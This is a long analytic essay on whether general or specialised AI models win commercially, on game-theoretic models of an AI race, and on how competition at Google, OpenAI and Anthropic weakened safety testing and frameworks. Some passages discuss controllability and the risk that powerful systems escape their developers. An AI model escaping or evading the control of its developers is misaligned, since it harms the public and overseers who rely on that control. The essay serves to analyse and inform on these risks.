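Both models are long out of date. Developers build many newer specialised language models by training a general model further on financial or medical material. A bank or hospital then has to decide whether that extra training is worth more than waiting for the next general model.

In finance, waiting for a better general model has often been a better choice than building a specialised one. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which itself presents finance models, acknowledges that earlier specialised models often became obsolete soon after new general ones appeared. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Two finance models, Dianjin-R1-7B and Fin-R1, did substantially worse than Qwen3-8B, a recent general model that itself scored only 40%. The paper concludes that the underlying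 general model largely sets the limit on what further training can achieve.

Specialised models do sometimes outperform general ones. *FEVO* (2025), which presents a family of finance models, reports that a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained further on finance, came top on most of its financial tests, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) found a smaller advantage for finance models in predicting how share prices would react to company disclosures. As a group, they did slightly better than general models over the shortest period and no better over the next one, and general Qwen models had the highest individual scores.

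Medicine has produced the best recent result for a specialised product. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The 620 questions came from doctors at work. For accuracy, the physicians preferred answers from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, 25 percentage points more often than its rivals' answers. The margin was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while physicians preferred GPT-5.5's answers 21 points less often than its rivals' answers.

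OpenEvidence had some advantages in this study, since the questions came from its own users and the company sent out the surveys. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI designed. Its largest lead, 39 points, was in the quality of its sources, which may depend as much on how a product searches the medical literature as on the model that writes the answer. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and do not conclude that general models are unsuited to the work.

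*Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) found less benefit from extra medical training when it tested models on previously unseen photographs of wounds. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62%, both ahead of the specialised medical models. Google's MedGemma did no better than Gemma 3, a general model without the medical training. The medical models were much smaller than ChatGPT and Claude, so size may explain part of the gap, as with GPT-4.

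A third medical comparison was close. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Doctorina, a clinical system, put the right diagnosis first in 82% of them, compared with 57% for eight physicians. The general model Kimi K3 came next, but Claude Opus 5, also a general model, was slightly ahead of both at choosing tests and treatments.

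These results suggest that training a general model on more text from one field gives a modest and often temporary advantage. A specialised product that relies on a general model, rather than competing with it, can do better by adding good sources and a procedure suited to the profession. Its maker can also replace the underlying model whenever a stronger one comes out.

### When is one model cheaper than many?

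A general model's economies of scope, the savings from using one system for several purposes, grow with the number of purposes.

Take an invented example. A general model costs $4 billion to build and another $0.2 billion to adapt to each domain, such as law or medicine. A specialised model costs $1 billion per domain. Serving n domains then costs

general route = 4 + 0.2n

specialised route = 1 × n

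in billions of dollars. The two are equal at n = 4 / (1 − 0.2) = 5. A firm that wants to serve three domains pays $4.6 billion for the general route and only $3 billion for specialists. With ten domains, the general route costs $6 billion and specialists cost $10 billion.

More generally, if G is the cost of the general model, a the cost of adapting it to one domain and s the cost of one specialist, the break-even point is

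n = G / (s − a)

If the general model's cost triples to $12 billion and nothing else changes, the firm needs 15 domains to break even. If instead the specialised models become half as expensive, it needs more than 13. Frontier training costs have risen for years, so developers have to find more uses for each model to justify the expense. This pushes them towards general systems, but it is also a risk if the new uses don't appear.

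This comparison only holds if both routes lead to equally good products. At BloombergGPT's estimated price, $4 billion would pay for about 1,500 specialised models, but few customers would want them if one general model did better at most of their tasks. A specialised legal model that has to read and reason as well as the best general model will cost nearly as much to build. If s rises to $3 billion, the break-even point falls to 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4, and the general route is cheaper from the second domain onwards. For a protein model, s can stay low because the model doesn't need to understand contracts. I expect this overlap between domains to matter more than any other factor in the comparison.

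Open-weight models change the calculation. A company that starts from one gets the $4 billion of general ability free and might spend $0.1 billion on turning it into a specialist. That is less than the general developer's own cost of adaptation, so building a general model would not be cheaper for this company, however many domains it covered. Somebody still has to pay for the general model. FEVO's developers could start from Qwen because Alibaba had already paid to develop it.

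Running costs can also favour specialised models. Suppose a general model costs $0.50 more per million tokens than a specialised one, and one domain uses two quadrillion tokens a year. The specialised model would save $1 billion a year, enough to pay for itself in the first year. A company with an enormous volume of simple, repetitive work therefore has reason to use a small model. Developers of general models respond by selling smaller, cheaper versions of them.

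A developer also has to decide what to build before it knows what customers will buy. Specialised models require it to pick a market before training, whereas a general model lets it try many markets afterwards and put its effort into the ones that pay, as Anthropic did with programming.

### The size of the prize

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he emphasises that a company with general AI can enter every sector at once instead of choosing one. But he thinks companies have a stronger reason for wanting AGI, which is that it could replace workers one for one, and that most of them avoid discussing this in public.

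Less general AI can make workers more productive and can even displace some of them. But to replace an employee entirely, an employer needs a system that can do everything the employee does. An accountant, for example, also calls clients, notices odd invoices and explains the figures to a manager. If software handles four fifths of the job, the employer still needs a person for the rest, and usually still has to pay a salary. Aguirre argues that businesses won't spend thousands of dollars a year on a productivity tool but would gladly spend that much to replace labour. Labour is a large part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so even a fraction of that labour would be worth trillions of dollars a year.

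Many businesses pay large sums for software that only assists their staff, so Aguirre's contrast is too sharp. Yet Anthropic has apparently reasoned in a similar way. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company planned to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, exceeded $30 trillion (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). Anthropic reportedly based its estimate on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on what customers now spend on software.

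The $30 trillion estimate is close to the total output of the US economy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, all listed American technology companies together earned $2.4 trillion in the previous year. One newsletter writer quoted by Nolan calls the estimate absurd. Anthropic reportedly aims for almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of the estimate.

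Even if AI could do $30 trillion worth of work, AI companies would not collect that much, because competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models and customers would keep most of the savings. Alex Brunicki, an investor quoted by Nolan, adds that Anthropic could lose business to industry-specific models built on cheaper open-source systems. The estimate is therefore poor evidence of future revenue, but much better evidence of what a developer wants its investors to imagine. No company could promise investors a market that large for a model that only reads X-rays.

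### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, think the field is wrong to aim for general intelligence. They argue that people seem general only because they can't see what they are bad at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player in history, who plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. In their view, evolution fitted people to a small range of tasks, and developers with limited resources should likewise concentrate on the tasks that matter.

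Part of their case rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for optimisation methods. A related result for learning is that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, someone sees two balls, each black or white, and has to guess the colour of a third. There are eight possible combinations. Whatever the first two balls look like, the third is black in one combination and white in another, so any rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight.

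The result depends on counting all eight combinations equally. If balls from the same box usually match, guessing that another ball will be the same colour as the first works better than chance. Real problems are similar, because language, physical objects and human institutions all have regularities that a learner can exploit.

The theorem therefore rules out a system that is best at every conceivable problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to use it against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. It doesn't rule out a single system that is best at law, medicine and programming, which have a lot in common. It also gives no general reason to prefer specialists, because they do no better than generalists when averaged over all conceivable problems.

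Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has objected that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. This dispute matters little to a company choosing what to build, because its customers only want help with problems in that fraction.

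Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument based on negative transfer, which happens when tasks compete for a model's capacity or pull its parameters in conflicting directions. They doubt that a system trained to fold laundry as well as predict protein structures could match one trained only on proteins, unless it developed specialised parts. Some large models already have such parts and use only a subset of their parameters for each query. But a developer can sell such a model as one general product, so specialisation inside a model doesn't have to lead to specialised products.

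AlphaFold is their main example of success. DeepMind designed AlphaFold's structure and training for one scientific problem, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. It was so much more accurate than earlier methods that Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The problem suited a specialised system unusually well. Experimenters had spent decades measuring protein structures and putting them in a public database, so DeepMind had both training data and a clear test of success. Few office jobs offer either. DeepMind also had a rich parent company and gave most of AlphaFold's predictions away, so the project is little evidence of whether a specialised system can pay for itself.

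Safety is another reason to specialise. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that the usual objections to specialisation concern human workers. Unlike a person, a program doesn't suffer from doing the same task all day. The paper also draws on computer security and on safety engineering, where engineers specify what a system should do and then check that it does. Testers can compare a protein model's predictions with measured structures, but nobody can write a complete list of what a general assistant should and shouldn't do.

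An experiment by Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, seems at first to show specialists beating a generalist in open competition. They set up an artificial economy in which AI agents answered research questions about company finances. At each step, agents bid for the right to act. The winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, so an agent earned money by leaving the problem in a state that others would pay to take over. Correct answers earned a reward from outside the economy. Variants of successful agents replaced those that ran out of money.

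Qi and colleagues added a generalist agent that could use every tool to an economy in which most agents could use only one, such as a search of company filings. The generalist multiplied briefly after about eleven tasks and then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. They explain that the specialists developed precise instructions for their own part of the work, while the generalist's became long and vague. In the main test, the economy of specialists answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with every tool.

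But every agent in this economy ran on the same general language model, and only their instructions, tools and bids differed. The experiment is evidence for dividing work among agents, but not for training separate specialised models. A company that adopted the method would still need a general model to run it on.

### Services, tools and agents

In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler forecast that advanced AI would take the form of a growing collection of specialised services. Many people at the time expected a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described one service that would translate, another that would design circuits, and others that would develop new services. Each would do a bounded task and stop. The collection as a whole could become superhuman at nearly everything without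 any one system having broad goals of its own, which Drexler thought would make it easier to control.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems built as tools, which only give information or advice for a person to act on, would turn into agents, which act themselves. Gwern's economic argument is that people are slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its AI act directly will outcompete one that waits for a person's approval. The technical argument is that a system that can choose which data to look at, which calculation to run and when to stop will learn more and solve harder problems than one that can only answer the questions it is given.

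Gwern's forecast has held up well. The leading chatbots of 2023 mostly answered questions, and their successors search the web, write and run programs, and correct their own mistakes. Nolan notes that AI companies now argue that their models can do office work from start to finish. An agent doesn't have to be general, since a program can trade on its own without being able to do anything else, but generality becomes more useful when the agent works on a long task. An agent that repairs software may have to read a complaint in Portuguese, look up a licence and work out why a test failed, and its developer can't predict which of these will come up.

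Drexler was partly right. People do use AI mostly for bounded tasks, and developers increasingly divide large jobs among several agents with separate roles, much as Qi and colleagues did. But his picture of separate services leaves out how many of them would run on the same few general models. This weakens the case that a collection of services is easier to control, because services that share a model can also share its faults.

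Aguirre describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from having all three together. AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow and passive, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. As a compromise, Aguirre proposes that developers keep building powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties, and believes these tools could deliver most of the medical and scientific benefits people hope for from AGI.

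Gwern's argument is a serious problem for this proposal. A company that sells a capable general tool can usually make it more valuable by letting it act, and if the company refuses to do so, a competitor may do it instead. Aguirre's own account of the profit in replacing workers supports Gwern's argument. Aguirre does not expect companies to hold back voluntarily, and calls for legal limits on the compute used to train and run AI and strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

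## Does competition make developers move faster and take more risk?

There is strong evidence that competition speeds up releases, and some evidence, mainly from Google and OpenAI, that it also weakens the checks before a release. It is harder to establish whether competition makes a catastrophe more likely, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and researchers have to rely on economic models. Most of these models predict that more competitors mean more danger, but in some, rivals hold back.

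### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk at that point depends only on the winner's precautions.

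A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is "enmity": a team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The trailing team can still finish first, but only if it makes up for its lower capability by choosing safety below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

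s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to

s > Δ/e

The leader sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, or at full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. If it took more precautions than Δ/e, the other team would have a reason to overtake it by taking fewer. The leader prefers to win, so it cuts its precautions until the other team no longer has that reason. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

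With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.9, the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is better for that team than the 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 it would get from the leader's victory. When the leader chooses 0.4, the trailing team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, so it gains nothing by undercutting. With the same lead, other levels of enmity give very different results.

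| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Both teams in this example know the odds, and a disaster is the worst outcome for both. A larger lead would also reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that was 0.5 ahead could take every precaution.

### More teams and shared aims

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the danger rises as the gap between the best two narrows. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the same range, so adding teams tends to bring the top two closer together. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

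The teams are safer if they know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster in the same example falls to 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

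Lowering enmity, or how much teams mind a rival's success, reduces the danger in every version of the model. In the example with public capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% with two teams, and from 83% to 67% with five. Five teams at half enmity are therefore about as dangerous as two at full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

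This complicates the critics' case, because they count a shared aim among the firms as part of the problem. If the firms' leaders all want safe AGI and would be content to see a rival build it, their agreement makes the race safer. But two firms can both want AGI and still have an enmity close to 1 if each believes the other would misuse it.

### What later models change

The 2013 model describes a race with a single finish line, in which safety only slows a team down. Falling behind has so far been less damaging in the AI market, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another and kept earning money while behind. This could change if AI takes over AI research, as in Cotra's scenario. The teams in the model also choose only once, so they cannot reward or punish each other's conduct.

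Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the danger rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

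Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons labs rush: they compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the risk its speed creates, since a catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them. In the main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a common rule set how much compute each lab could use for research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

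The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison between the two reasons is more informative. When the effect of removing each reason is averaged over both possible orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44%. In the main example, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the labs still race.

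Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, since Armstrong and colleagues considered knowledge of who is ahead, whereas publication would remove the lead. In practice, firms publish late and keep a lot secret.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports the most hopeful result. It models two firms that can change speed at any moment and can see each other's progress. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

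If that risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but never rules out racing.

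Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm could build a large lead before its rival could respond. Since firms in their model can react to what they learn, openness about capabilities helps there, although it does harm in the 2013 model. One weakness is that their model assumes both firms know how great the danger is. A firm that wrongly believed the danger was low would have reason to race even if the true risk were high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

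*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. It argues that a catastrophe that would hurt the winner and the loser equally cancels out when a firm compares winning with losing, so fear of coming second determines the firm's choice, however large the risk. The two papers differ on whether a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses makes both firms safer, so the size of the risk affects its decision.

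*Against racing to AGI* disputes the more basic assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. If one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, it also increases the dangers both face, so the first side may do better by holding back.

Competition can delay releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may wait for others to deploy a new technology so that it can learn from their experience. They find premature deployment more likely when first movers gain an advantage and when the firms' technologies are similar. Frontier developers build very similar models, so the second condition seems to hold, which makes them more likely to rush deployment than to wait.

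### Failures that customers notice

Competition gives firms more reason to prevent mistakes that drive customers away. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models travel agencies that all use a chatbot built on the same language model. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the model, competing agencies generally spend more on preventing such errors than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take business from the others.

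The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little on safety because the agencies keep part of the benefit of a safer model. Tsoy considers only errors with modest consequences, not catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also separates the two. It predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable spending on safety against many types of accident, but argues that frontier developers neglect research into unlikely catastrophes. An agency soon hears about bad legal advice, but it can't tell from years of good service whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon.

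### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

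The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just chosen it, and that players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

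The first of these patterns was consistent across the statistical models, while the effect of being behind was significant in one full version and not in another. Both findings came from exploratory analysis and need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would endanger others to win. It does suggest that people copy a rival's carelessness even when only they can lose by it.

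### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it had not offered the public a similar product. At a staff meeting soon after ChatGPT's release, employees asked whether Google was losing its advantage. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, its head of AI at the time, replied that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google and that it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". According to Gizmodo, the company had no plans to rush its models out.

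Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company had invested too little in the technology and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

Google soon became less cautious. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red", and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that reviewed products for ethical problems that it might have to compromise. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

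Employees who tested Google's new chatbot, Bard, found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and that some of its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, one employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed, and asked Google not to launch it. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards as an "experiment".

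Gennai told Bloomberg the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

This is unusually good evidence because it covers one company over a few months in which the main change was a rival's success. Competition affected the launch date and the standard Bard had to meet. But Google's earlier caution seems to have protected its brand at least as much as the public, and bad advice from a chatbot is far less serious than a catastrophe. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, welcomed the new urgency at a company whose engineers had sometimes struggled to get access to its best models.

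Three years later, in December 2025, OpenAI declared its own "code red" to improve ChatGPT, shortly after Google released Gemini 3 to praise from analysts (Fortune, 2025).

### Testing times and safety frameworks

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its new model o3. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said that the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless".

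The length of a test is a crude measure of its quality, since experience and automation let testers do more in a week than they once could. OpenAI also says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards, so they could find out what the models could do. Still, automation doesn't help much with abilities that nobody has thought to test for. The testers' complaints are stronger evidence of a problem than the dates alone.

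Developers have also planned for rivals being less careful. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards that each one requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and announce the change, and it would have to remain more protective than the rival. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, and the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause.

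Defenders of these clauses usually argue that a firm adds little danger by matching what a rival has already done. This is reasonable for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each additional powerful system could also escape its developer.

The clauses could also deter recklessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat that everyone will race later can lead firms to hold back now. But such a threat only deters a firm that would be worse off in the resulting race, and a firm that is already behind may think it has little to lose.

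Two events in 2026 suggest different answers. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy under competitive pressure in February, and that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement-learning run in August after cybersecurity researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under OpenAI's own framework. Some of OpenAI's business customers lost access in the middle of their work. If this account is right, a leading firm paused because of its voluntary framework, at a real commercial cost, even with strong competitors close behind.

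### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that commercial competition can lower standards, but argues that firms can also compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defines the "Race to the Top" as showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using market-like forces to spread it, rather than as building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

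The main force Amodei describes is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

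The mechanism is plausible because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But the evidence for its strength comes from Amodei, who heads the company that benefits most from the argument, and he names no company that changed its behavior for this reason.

Safety frameworks offer a partial test of whether competition produces a race to the top. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months, as one would expect in such a race. But governments were also asking for frameworks, and several developers promised them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so imitation can't fully explain their spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Competitors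 may also copy a framework's format without matching its substance.

Economic models give some support to the idea that one firm's restraint can slow its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. Gan agrees that they would in the main example, but only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. A commitment is also hard to believe if the firm can revise it whenever it likes, and Anthropic revised its own in February. Neither model includes recruits or customers who reward good conduct, so the effect could be stronger than either predicts.

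Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" in that a leading company has more influence to improve others' practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes, and writes that the company has given up revenue and some of its lead for its mission. But he has concluded that the industry now needs to slow down, and he proposes legislation to make that happen.

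In most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team makes the race more dangerous, which suggests that the founding of Anthropic added to the risk. A new team can offset this if it gets far enough ahead to take more precautions, or if the other teams trust it enough that their enmity falls. Anthropic's lead has usually been weeks or months, which leaves little time for extra precautions.

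Recruits, customers and journalists also can't reward practices they don't know about. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies first use their most advanced systems internally, and that very little about this use is public. They expect companies to have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A firm could move faster by cutting corners on such a model without losing customers or job applicants.

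## Do the leading firms share an ideology?

The leading firms mostly share the goal of building AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They also share much of their method, which is to train larger models with more compute. Their moral and political views differ much more. Critics who call the firms ideologically aligned can mean that they share a goal, a method, or moral and political views, and these critics sometimes treat a shared goal as proof of a shared worldview.

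### The goal

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies with the stated goal of building AGI. Other companies have since announced similar aims, some using the word "superintelligence" for AI well beyond human ability.

| Developer | Aim, as the firm or its leader states it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity |
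| Anthropic | A safe transition for the world through transformative AI |
| Google DeepMind | Responsible AI that benefits humanity; its head, Demis Hassabis, openly aims at AGI |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control |
| xAI | AI that helps people understand the universe |
| DeepSeek | AGI |
| Alibaba | AGI first, then superintelligence |

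The firms don't agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Yet Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale of levels instead of a single threshold. Amodei dislikes the term and writes about "powerful AI". The AI Now Institute notes that an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits.

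These differences involve values as well as wording. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. A definition based on economically valuable work, for example, leaves out unpaid care for children and parents, however much intelligence it takes. So the firms agree more on building increasingly general systems than on what would count as AGI. That is enough for the critics' argument about generality, since a developer gets closer to meeting any of these definitions by making its system good at more things.

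### The belief in scaling

In early 2017, OpenAI's leaders tried to work out a plausible path to AGI. They concluded that it would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year, according to an account by Altman quoted in the journalist Brian Merchant's *AI Generated Business* (2024). In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published the best-known paper on scaling laws. Several of them, including Amodei and the physicist Jared Kaplan, later founded Anthropic. Two of the three leading firms therefore got their belief in scaling from the same group of people.

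The leaders disagree about whether scale is enough to reach AGI. Hassabis has said that AGI will probably need one or two further breakthroughs. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own company, said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. LeCun, who doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI, left Meta around the same time to build a different kind of system. But all the large developers keep buying chips. This would make commercial sense even for a firm that didn't expect AGI, because customers pay more for better models.

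Researchers outside the firms used to be much more sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, asked 24 experienced researchers to report on the state of the field and also surveyed its wider community. The survey received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Of those who answered a question about scaling up current approaches, 76% thought it was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to the AI Now Institute, 84% said in answer to another question that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI.

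The respondents also had different priorities from the firms. Asked to choose, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. But most either opposed halting AGI research or thought nobody could enforce a halt, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*.

The survey represents the whole field imperfectly because respondents volunteered and chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the figures on AGI may also come from well under 475 people. The respondents also had more faith than the firms in symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. About 62% of those who answered thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

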